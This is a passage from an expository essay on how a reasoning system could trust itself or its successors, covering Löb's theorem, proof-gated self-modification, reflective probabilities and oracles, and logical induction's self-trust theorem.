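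An external reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project noted two omissions, and Soares agreed. Fallenstein and Kumar used self-updating programs as motivation but did not work through an example. They also defined what counts as a proof in inner HOL but, as far as the reviewer could tell, did not write a program within HOL that could check one. The operating system would need such a checker to inspect the proofs that come with its updates. The reviewer warned that the approach might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict.

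The next step was to build toy agents in HOL that reasoned by model polymorphism. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, supported the project, and its profile *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) lists a recommended grant of $36,750. In September 2016 Soares reported that the work had been "slow going" because HOL itself needed development. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage developers of verification software to make tools for self-modifying systems.

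Kumar and Fallenstein were still presenting the project the following January. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), they called proofs about AI in general premature because nobody had a clear specification of what an AI should do. Nobody seems to have published toy agents afterwards. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists a verified proof checker for higher-order logic, published by Oskar Abrahamsson in 2020, which is the kind of component the reviewer had found missing. The 2015 work shows that a real theorem prover can derive the principle behind model polymorphism, but nobody appears to have run a self-modifying program that uses it.

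### Do modifications with proofs attached need self-trust?

Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, can replace its entire proof checker. It accepts a new checker if given a proof that the old one can prove everything the new one can. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, even when the new checker is an exact copy, because the proof compares the two checkers without establishing that either is right. The drawback is that a new checker may find shorter proofs but can never prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to explore a version of HOL that would accept any new checker whose theorems were provably true. This would require a reflection principle.

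Amin's proposal resembles Milawa in this respect. It also divides the work as the suggester and checker did, between a proposer, which may be a large language model, and a small trusted program called the gate. Amin's main example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose users can change how it applies functions. One change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The proof, written for the proof checker Lean, shows that the change is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that programs that already worked still give the same results, so (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

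These changes do not require the system to trust its own proofs in general. The property to be preserved is fixed in advance, and if each change preserves it, so does any series of changes. Each proof is about the interpreter, and none has to establish that Lean's theorems are true. The designer trusts Lean from outside, and Lean's proof checker stays the same throughout, like the installer in the simpler version of the operating system.

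But Amin also allows the system to change the gate's policy, with the approval of another gate one level up. Suppose the upper gate requires a proof that the new lower gate will admit only conservative extensions. If the lower gate relies on Lean proofs, the upper gate needs a proof that every change Lean proves to be a conservative extension is one. This is part of the soundness schema for Lean. If the proof must also be in Lean, Löb's theorem rules it out, even when the new gate is identical to the old one.

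The system could avoid this as Milawa does, by requiring a proof that the new gate admits only changes the old one would have admitted. The gate could then become stricter or faster, but not more permissive. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

Preserving a fixed property may be enough for an interpreter, but an agent that acts in the world can also build other machines. If those machines must also pass the gate, and will act on their own proofs, the agent again has to show that those proofs can be trusted.

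## Can a system have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities?

A proof-based agent can rely on another reasoner only if it can prove that the reasoner is right. Christiano brought to MIRI's first workshop the idea of a system with accurate probabilities about its own probabilities. The idea was attractive because an agent whose beliefs come in degrees might need less than a proof.

The idea was a response to a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936. No consistent theory that contains PA can define truth for its own language. Suppose such a theory had a formula True and proved, for every φ,

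True(φ) ↔ φ.

The construction that produced Löb's sentence L also produces a sentence S equivalent to "S is not true". The theory would then prove that S is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction.

In an excerpt included in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász review the usual responses. One is to discuss the truth of a language only in a stronger language, much as T+1 is used to justify trust in T. Another is to accept that sentences like S are neither true nor false. They found the second response unsatisfying because the language then has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless self-referential sentences become undefined too. They proposed looking for a formula for probability instead of one for truth.

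### Knowing a probability to within any margin

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to φ. To let the system reason about P, we add a symbol Prob to its language. "Prob(φ) < 0.5" is then a sentence like any other, and P gives it a probability too. P is coherent if it gives 1 to every theorem of the underlying theory and 0 to every contradiction, and always satisfies

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

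Coherence alone does not connect Prob with P. A coherent system could give φ probability 1 while being certain that Prob(φ) = 0. The 2013 reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Conversely, if the system assigns positive probability to "Prob(φ) is between a and b, inclusive", then P(φ) is in that range.

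The strictness of the limits a and b matters. Let G be the sentence "Prob(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the system would be certain that Prob(G) < 1. That is G itself, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1. If the system also had to know this value exactly, it would be certain that Prob(G) = 1 and hence that G is false, which would make P(G) = 0. Under the actual principle, it is certain only that Prob(G) lies in ranges such as 0.999 to 1.001, which include values below 1, for which G is true.

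Yudkowsky's example was "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Call it W.

- If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that its probability for W was below 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.4, it would be certain that W was false, so P(W) would be 0.
- If P(W) is exactly 0.3, it is certain that Prob(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower range around 0.3. It gives 30 per cent to Prob(W) being very slightly below 0.3, where W is true, and 70 per cent to its not being below.

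Only the last case is consistent. The system is certain that its probability for W is above 0.2999 and unsure only whether that probability is below 0.3.

### Why such an assignment exists

W also illustrates the proof that some P satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. Suppose P gives W probability x, and let Q be an assignment that gives probability 1 to every true statement about P of the form "a < Prob(φ) < b". Then Q must give W probability 1 if x is below 0.3 and probability 0 if x is above 0.3. If x is exactly 0.3, those statements establish only that Prob(W) is extremely close to 0.3, so Q may give W any probability.

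The graph of Q(W) against x is a horizontal line at height 1 up to x = 0.3, a vertical drop there, and a horizontal line at height 0 afterwards. The diagonal, where Q(W) = x, crosses the vertical part at height 0.3. If Q had to assign probability 1 to P's exact values, Q(W) would be 0 at x = 0.3. The vertical part would shrink to its bottom point, and the graph would no longer meet the diagonal.

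The full proof treats each assignment of probabilities as a point in a space with one dimension for each sentence. It pairs every coherent P with the set of coherent assignments Q that are certain of all the true ranges for P. This set is never empty, because we can always interpret Prob as meaning P. Any mixture of two members is also a member, and the graph of the pairing includes its own boundary because the ranges exclude their endpoints. Given these conditions, a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, so this P is certain of all the true ranges for itself.

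Kakutani's theorem does not give a way to find P, and in 2013 nobody knew of one. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, later replaced the symbol Prob with a formula that defines a particular assignment. This creates a new difficulty because the underlying theory T has no axioms about a newly added symbol, but it may prove statements about a formula, and these could conflict with the reflection principle.

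Eisenstat and his co-author dealt with this by making the assignment unpredictable to T. The procedure that defines it first searches for a proof in T that it will not give some finite list of sentences probabilities in certain ranges. If it finds one, it gives the sentences probabilities in those ranges. T could also prove that this had happened, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, it therefore can't prove that any finite pattern of probabilities won't occur, and the fixed-point argument works.

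However, T can prove hardly anything specific about the assignment. Running the procedure also requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary program could carry out the procedure, because no program can compute even a coherent assignment for a theory like PA. One commenter on the post argued that the first limitation was minor, since a system that held no false beliefs about itself could learn the rest by observing its own probabilities.

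### What the system cannot believe about itself

The system is certain of the sentence G, "Prob(G) < 1". It is also certain that Prob(G) is greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, so the gap between Prob(G) and 1 would have to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

Fallenstein proved that this is unavoidable. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* explains that every coherent P that satisfies the principle gives probability zero to the possibility that the numbers it reasons about are just the ordinary ones. The proof relies on countable additivity, the usual rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them holds. Each of the possibilities "the gap is greater than 0.1", "the gap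 is greater than 0.01" and so on has probability zero, so by countable additivity the probability that the gap has any ordinary positive size is also zero. The post constructs an alternative that obeys the addition rule only for finitely many possibilities at a time. This alternative satisfies a version of the reflection principle and needs no infinitesimals.

A further limit matters more for self-trust. The system has accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities, but it cannot believe the general statement that it always does. Let R be the statement "Prob is coherent and, for every φ, a and b, if a < Prob(φ) < b, then Prob(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1". *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P(R) must be zero if P itself is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. The argument uses G again:

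1. Suppose R is true. If Prob(G) were less than 1, R would make the system certain of this, and so certain of G, and Prob(G) would be 1. So R implies that Prob(G) = 1, which means that G is false.
2. If P(R) were even 0.01, P(G) could therefore be at most 0.99.
3. But then the system would be certain that Prob(G) < 1. This is G, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction.

The post came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein. They had hoped the system would give its own reflection principle at least a small probability, because it could then assume the principle was true and reason from there, learning more about itself each time it repeated the step. It can't do this if it gives the principle a probability of zero.

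Weaker principles work better. One requires only that the system's average estimate of its own expected value for a quantity equal that expected value. A proof posted in December 2015 shows that some probability assignments satisfy this requirement for a certain class of quantities and give probability 1 to the claim that they satisfy it.

### Where Löb's derivation breaks

Soon after the first results, Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system of this kind is still limited by Löb's theorem. He replaced "φ is provable" with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a", for a small number a, and went through Löb's proof line by line.

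Two of the three conditions on provability carry over with little change. If the system proves φ, it proves that Prob(φ) is as close to 1 as we like. If it gives high probabilities to φ and to "if φ, then ψ", it gives ψ a probability only a little lower. The condition □φ → □□φ needs some slack, because the system never knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives φ a probability of at least 91 per cent, it can be almost certain that this probability is at least 90 per cent, but not that it is at least 91 per cent.

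Suppose the system proves "if Prob(φ) ≥ 80%, then φ". Following Löb, let L be the sentence "if Prob(L) ≥ 90%, then φ". The derivation now goes like this:

1. Suppose Prob(L) is at least 91 per cent.
2. The system is then almost certain that Prob(L) is at least 90 per cent.
3. L and "Prob(L) ≥ 90%" together imply φ, so the system gives φ a probability of nearly 91 per cent or more.
4. This is above 80 per cent, so φ follows by assumption.

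The system has proved "if Prob(L) ≥ 91%, then φ". In Löb's original proof, the corresponding line was L itself. Here L has 90% in place of 91%, so the system has not yet proved L, because its proof does not cover the case where Prob(L) is, say, 90.5%. We can make the gap between the two thresholds as small as we like, but if it were zero, the rest of Löb's proof would go through.

Armstrong also showed that no other proof of the theorem could work. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that Prob(0 = 1) is below 90%. It can therefore prove "if Prob(0 = 1) ≥ 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove the corresponding statement, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", only if PA were inconsistent.

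A probabilistic system would therefore handle the pair 3 and 5 in the two-register example. It proves that the pair does not pay $20, so it can also prove that it assigns a low probability to the claim that the pair does. This is an improvement, but the argument applies only to statements the system has already refuted, and a parent needs assurance about conclusions it has not yet reached.

Accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities do not provide that assurance. Take PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" as the underlying theory. It is consistent, so the 2013 theorem gives a coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle. The resulting system is certain of something false, and its beliefs about its own probabilities are still accurate. It knows what it believes, which is no evidence that its beliefs are true. An agent that wants to rely on a successor with more time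 to think also needs some account of how probabilities improve with thought, and P never changes. (Logical inductors, a later invention, do have probabilities that improve in this way.)

Using P to make decisions raises a separate problem. A reader of the 2013 draft described an agent that chooses between two payments. Let H be the sentence "Prob(H) < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1 for the same reason that W has probability 0.3. Option A pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, so its expected value is $9. Option B pays $5.

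Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B, and it estimates each option's payment by assuming that it chooses that option. The reflection principle doesn't constrain what the agent believes under an assumption it gives probability zero, so it may believe that H would be true if it chose A. Option A then looks worthless, so the agent takes the $5, and its certainty that it would choose B turns out to be correct.

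### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Two years later, *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoided this problem by having the agent work out what would happen if its output were replaced by each option in turn. It also used programs instead of sentences. The paper starts with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

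Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will foresee this and choose tails. The first will foresee that and choose tails too, so it was not going to choose heads. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither will ever finish. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use a halting oracle.

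A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle. The question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. If M always stops and returns 0 or 1, the oracle must follow three rules:

| Probability that M returns 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always yes |
| Less than p | Always no |
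| Exactly p | Either, and it may choose at random |

A program can ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always return 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and the third rule applies. The random answers avoid a contradiction here, just as the system's uncertainty about whether Prob(W) was just below 0.3 did earlier. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once.

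An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 would earn it $20 and action 1 would earn it $15, and rescale these payoffs to utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2,

which is 0.375 in this case. It asks whether this probability is greater than one half, hears no, and takes action 0. In general, the answer is yes when action 1 is better and no when action 0 is better. The payoffs may depend on what other agents do, and those agents may be consulting the oracle about this one.

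When several agents of this kind interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, with the oracle supplying the randomness. Game theory usually specifies the players in advance and assumes they can choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues recovered its central idea, the Nash equilibrium, with players that are ordinary parts of the environment.

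Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. For example, two people walking towards each other can avoid colliding if both step left or both step right. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one they reach depends on the oracle. Sharing an oracle therefore solves part of the coordination problem that real agents would have to solve themselves.

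### The button again

Neither approach avoids the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an infinite sequence of agents, each of which must press a button unless the oracle indicates that some later agent is certain to press it. Each agent has a program that outputs whether that agent or any later one presses the button. This program queries the oracle about the next agent's program.

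Suppose agent 5's program had a probability below 1 of reporting a press. Agent 6's program would too, since a press by agent 6 or later also counts for agent 5. But then agent 5 would have to press the button, and its program would report a press with certainty, which contradicts the assumption. So every program must report a press with certainty, and no agent has to press the button. The oracle can be right about every program's output even if the button is never pressed, because each program relies on the next one's output and none has to check whether the button was pressed.

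According to the post, Christiano's logic fails in a similar way. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which very late actions matter very little, as with discounted rewards. One commenter found it hard to take a problem about infinite waiting seriously. The paradox shows that a set of beliefs can support one another perfectly without any of them depending on the facts, not that a real machine would wait forever. A longer but finite sequence of agents would not make that kind of support any better.

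### The revival in 2025

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed how to construct a reflective oracle, which the first existence proof had not done. Their oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right answer, but without indicating how close they are. No reflective oracle is computable. Reflective oracles answer questions about what programs return, but they can't in general serve as halting oracles, because their random answers remove too much information.

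The grain of truth problem in the title comes from 1993 work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Players who assign probabilities to their opponents' possible strategies, and update them as they play, will learn to predict one another if each gives the others' actual strategies a probability above zero. This condition, called the grain of truth, is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. The set of strategies it considers must therefore include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

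Small sets with this property are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, and that defect permanently once anyone has defected. A player's best strategy is in this set whatever it believes about which of these strategies its opponent is using. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a far larger set. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the strategies in it.

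The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom wrote that paper, report that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. Their new proof covers that problem, showing that players in a repeated game with known rules come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who do not know the rules can still do so by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

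*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, is mainly about this kind of self-prediction. The agents it describes assign probabilities to whole universes that include them, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. As an agent learns what it tends to do, it also learns about other agents that resemble it. Universes with simpler descriptions get higher initial probabilities, and two similar agents can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones, so an agent starts out expecting others to resemble it somewhat.

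In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, the agents of *Reflective Oracles* defect, because each evaluates its actions as if the other's action would stay the same. An agent of the new kind treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it expects its copy to cooperate if it does, and it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents settle into a new type of equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. They use reflective oracles to show that agents able to consider every computable universe can also predict one another.

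These results explain how reasoners of equal power can model one another without an endless regress, which is a narrower problem than how an agent can trust its successor. An agent with a reflective oracle can find, to any precision, the probability that a successor with the same oracle will take each action, but under the Vingean principle a parent should not need to calculate these probabilities.

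## Does logical induction let a reasoner trust its later self?

The probability assignments of 2013 give probability 1 to every theorem of the underlying theory, however long its proof. This follows from the ordinary laws of probability, under which B must be at least as probable as A if A implies B. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys these laws must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

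*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates what the laws of probability leave out with a computer whose output we want to predict. We may not know its input, which might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, and more observation settles that doubt. Or we may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the answer. This second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and more thinking settles it.

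A reasoner that runs a known program could describe today the computation that will determine what it believes about φ next week. If it had no logical uncertainty, it would already know the output of that computation. It would then learn nothing from further thought, and the Vingean principle would not apply.

### A market in mathematical statements

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Avoiding every Dutch book therefore requires knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, weakened this requirement. Their reasoner has to withstand only bookmakers with limited computing power, and it may lose to them as long as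 its total losses stay bounded.

Logical induction treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and Pₙ(φ), the price on day n, is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A theorem prover publishes results over time. By day n it might have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that read the prices each day and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that each trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

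We value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations can rise without limit but never fall below some fixed level. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, for example, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was proved, gain 50 cents every day. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and they are worth at least $10 in every case PA has not ruled out. A trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market, so the prices have to change.

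Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader dealing in the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, so no price would stop it from trading. If its orders vary continuously, there must be some price at which it neither buys nor sells. Continuity thus prevents a self-referential paradox, as do the excluded endpoints in the 2013 reflection principle and the random answers of a reflective oracle.

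Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices:

1. Number all the efficient traders, and on day n consider the first n of them.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars.
3. Scale down the orders of trader number k with budget b by a factor of 2 to the power k + b, and add all the orders together. The result is one combined trader whose possible losses are limited.
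4. Search for prices at which the combined trader's orders for the day can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The combined trader can never gain more than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 and so on, which adds up to at most $1. If any single trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk, its scaled-down version would give the combined trader unlimited gains too. So no efficient trader exploits these prices. An ordinary program can carry out these four steps, whereas the 2013 theorem gave no way to find its assignment.

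### A distant digit of π

Let A(n) be a function that grows so fast that nobody could compute digit number A(n) of π by day n, and let Sₙ be the statement "that digit is a 7", which is easy to write down. Suppose an inductor's price for a share in Sₙ on day n were always 6 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait until the theorem prover settled that digit, and then buy another. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand shares cost $60 and pay about $100. If the price were always 15 cents, the trader would sell instead. Either way its profits would have no limit, so Pₙ(Sₙ) must approach 10 per cent. When the theorem prover later reaches a digit, the price of that digit's share moves to $1 or to nothing.

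This conclusion assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of these digits of π in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If such a method existed, traders would use it and the prices would come to reflect it.

If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, no matter how long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, started trusting the later ones. Yudkowsky said we come to trust PA in the same way, by generalising from its record.

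Goodstein's sequences fit this description, since PA proves each case separately and the cases are easy to write out. An inductor based on PA therefore comes to give the nth statement a probability near 1 by day n, long before anyone has published its proof. PA neither proves nor refutes the general statement, and an inductor's probability for any such statement ends up strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor can give the general statement a substantial probability, but that probability doesn't approach 1 as it does for the individual cases.

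### What an inductor can know about itself

A program computes an inductor's prices, so PA can describe them, and traders can buy and sell shares in statements about the market. The results below assume that the underlying theory is consistent and can describe computations. They apply to sequences of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write out, and they hold in the limit as n grows.

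An inductor learns what its current beliefs are. Pₙ(φₙ) is the probability it gives the sentence φₙ on day n, and each day has a lower limit aₙ, an upper limit bₙ and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero. The inductor's probability on day n for "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" approaches 1 if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the limits by more than the margin, and 0 if it is outside them by more than the margin. Nothing is guaranteed when Pₙ(φₙ) is within the margin of a limit. The 2013 principle required complete certainty at once, for every sentence, whereas an inductor becomes nearly certain, and only over time.

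Self-referential sentences do not undermine this. Let p be a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < p". Then Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky's sentence W had to have a probability of 0.3. If p is 80 per cent, traders would buy if they thought the price was more than 80 per cent likely to fall below 80 cents, and sell if they thought this was less likely.

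Unlike the 2013 system, an inductor needs no infinitesimals here. The price on day n is an ordinary fraction that is either below 0.8 or not, and anyone with enough computing power can check which the next day.

An inductor also learns to expect no contradiction from its theory, up to a given length of proof. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor gives on day n to the theory having no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for other consistent theories, including stronger ones, so an inductor based on PA learns to trust ZFC to this extent if ZFC is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results alone are unimpressive, because a program that assumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would satisfy them. Such a program would go on trusting inconsistent theories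 for a very long time. By contrast, given a series of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can write out, an inductor gives probability near 1 by day n to the nth theory being inconsistent, for large n, even if the shortest contradiction is enormously long.

The unlimited claim that PA is consistent has no proof or disproof in PA, so its probability settles strictly between 0 and 1. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty in a true generalisation as it checks more cases. No computable method can do this for every true generalisation and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

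Even so, an inductor copes better with a false axiom than the proof-based agent did. That agent believed PA inconsistent and might wait forever for a program to find the contradiction. An inductor with the same theory also becomes certain that the program stops eventually. But for any computable function f, the theory refutes each claim that the program stops within f(n) steps, so the inductor learns to give those claims probabilities near zero.

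### Trusting later beliefs

Ordinary probability theory already contains a weak form of trust in the future. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, you should be convinced today. Logical inductors satisfy a similar rule for beliefs that change through thinking. Let f(n) be a day after n, whether the next day or one extremely far off, that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). As n grows, the gap between Pₙ(φₙ), the inductor's price for the sentence φₙ on day n, and the price it expects on day n to give φₙ on day f(n) shrinks to zero.

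A reasoner can satisfy this rule without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner that assigns φ a probability of 50 per cent. It is sure that it will later have time to work out whether φ is true, and equally sure that it will then assign φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is therefore also 50 per cent, which satisfies the rule, even though it thinks its later self will be wrong about φ.

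A reasoner that trusted its later self would satisfy something closer to this:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

A reasoner that trusts its later self should become at least 95 per cent confident of φ when it learns that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of φ. Logical inductors do not satisfy this rule exactly, and they shouldn't. Suppose φ is the sentence "P_later(φ) < p", where p is the threshold, here 95 per cent. A reasoner that learns the later probability is above p knows that φ is false and should give it a probability of zero. The present reasoner has an advantage over its later self because it knows the later probability exactly.

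The self-trust theorem therefore blurs the threshold. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later probability is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.02, a later probability of 0.96 gets a weight of one half. Write 1(φ) for a quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n. The theorem is that

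Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

apart from a shortfall that vanishes as n grows. Both p and δ may vary from day to day, and δ must be positive. Suppose the inductor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its later probability for φₙ will be above 97 per cent, and no chance that it will be between 95 and 97. It must then give at least about 9.5 per cent to the possibility that its later self is this confident and φₙ is true.

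The soundness schema has the same purpose as self-trust, but it turns a proof of φ into certainty about φ, with no margin for error. Self-trust compares expected values, allows a margin at the threshold, and adds no axiom from which Löb's argument could start. In Armstrong's version of the derivation, a small gap between two thresholds also stopped the proof.

If the theory refutes a statement, such as the claim that 3 and 5 pay $20 in the two-register example, the left-hand side of the inequality approaches zero. The right-hand side must then approach zero too, so the inductor becomes nearly certain that its later self will not be confident in the statement.

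Armstrong's argument covered only refuted statements like this one. The self-trust theorem also covers statements that the inductor has not yet settled, and it satisfies the Vingean principle because the inductor does not need to know what it will conclude. The inductor still judges its later self by its own standards, so if it had "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, it would trust its later certainty of a falsehood.

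### What the guarantees leave out

A parent has to approve a successor on a particular day, but none of these theorems guarantees that a logical inductor's prices are reasonable on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price on day 23 to zero and all the theorems would still hold, even if an agent had to use those prices to make an irreversible decision that day.

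There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against the named days for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is provable, the search will find a proof. If it is not, its price settles below $1, so for a small enough margin we will eventually see the price outside that margin after the named day. But no program can decide which statements a theory like PA proves, so no program can name those days.

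The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying one set after another against a combination of traders that grows every day. Garrabrant and colleagues intended it as a theoretical ideal, comparable to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method for predicting observations. Solomonoff's method has influenced practical techniques that combine the advice of many predictors. Garrabrant's group thought a similar approach with simple traders in a narrow field might work, but had not tested it.

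An inductor also makes forecasts without choosing actions. It can't focus its computation on a question that matters for a decision. If we want its probability for Goldbach's conjecture, we have to wait while it works on everything else as well. And an agent that chooses between actions must ask what would happen if its program produced an output that it will not produce. The agent that took $5 because it wrongly believed the better option was worthless made a mistake on such a question. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything at all follows from assuming it is false. An inductor may give reasonable answers before it learns that an assumption is false, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that it does.

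### Conclusions that later arguments can overturn

An inductor's trust in its later self comes from traders who would profit from any lasting pattern of mistakes. A parent considering a new design may have no track record for it, and would like to judge it by the reasons to expect it to work. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study reasons that fall short of proof. Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13.

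Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If we don't know how the primality of x is related to that of x + 2, we can provisionally treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about one chance in 85 that both are prime. The same reasoning for larger numbers predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes. It also predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. We withdraw that estimate once we notice this. For twin primes, the known corrections only raise the estimated number by about 30 per cent, but until there is a proof, a further argument could still overturn the prediction.

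Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, to evaluate such arguments. It would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker takes a statement and an attempted proof and accepts, rejects or remains undecided. New arguments can change the guess in either direction, but if one of them amounts to a proof, the guess must agree with it regardless of the others.

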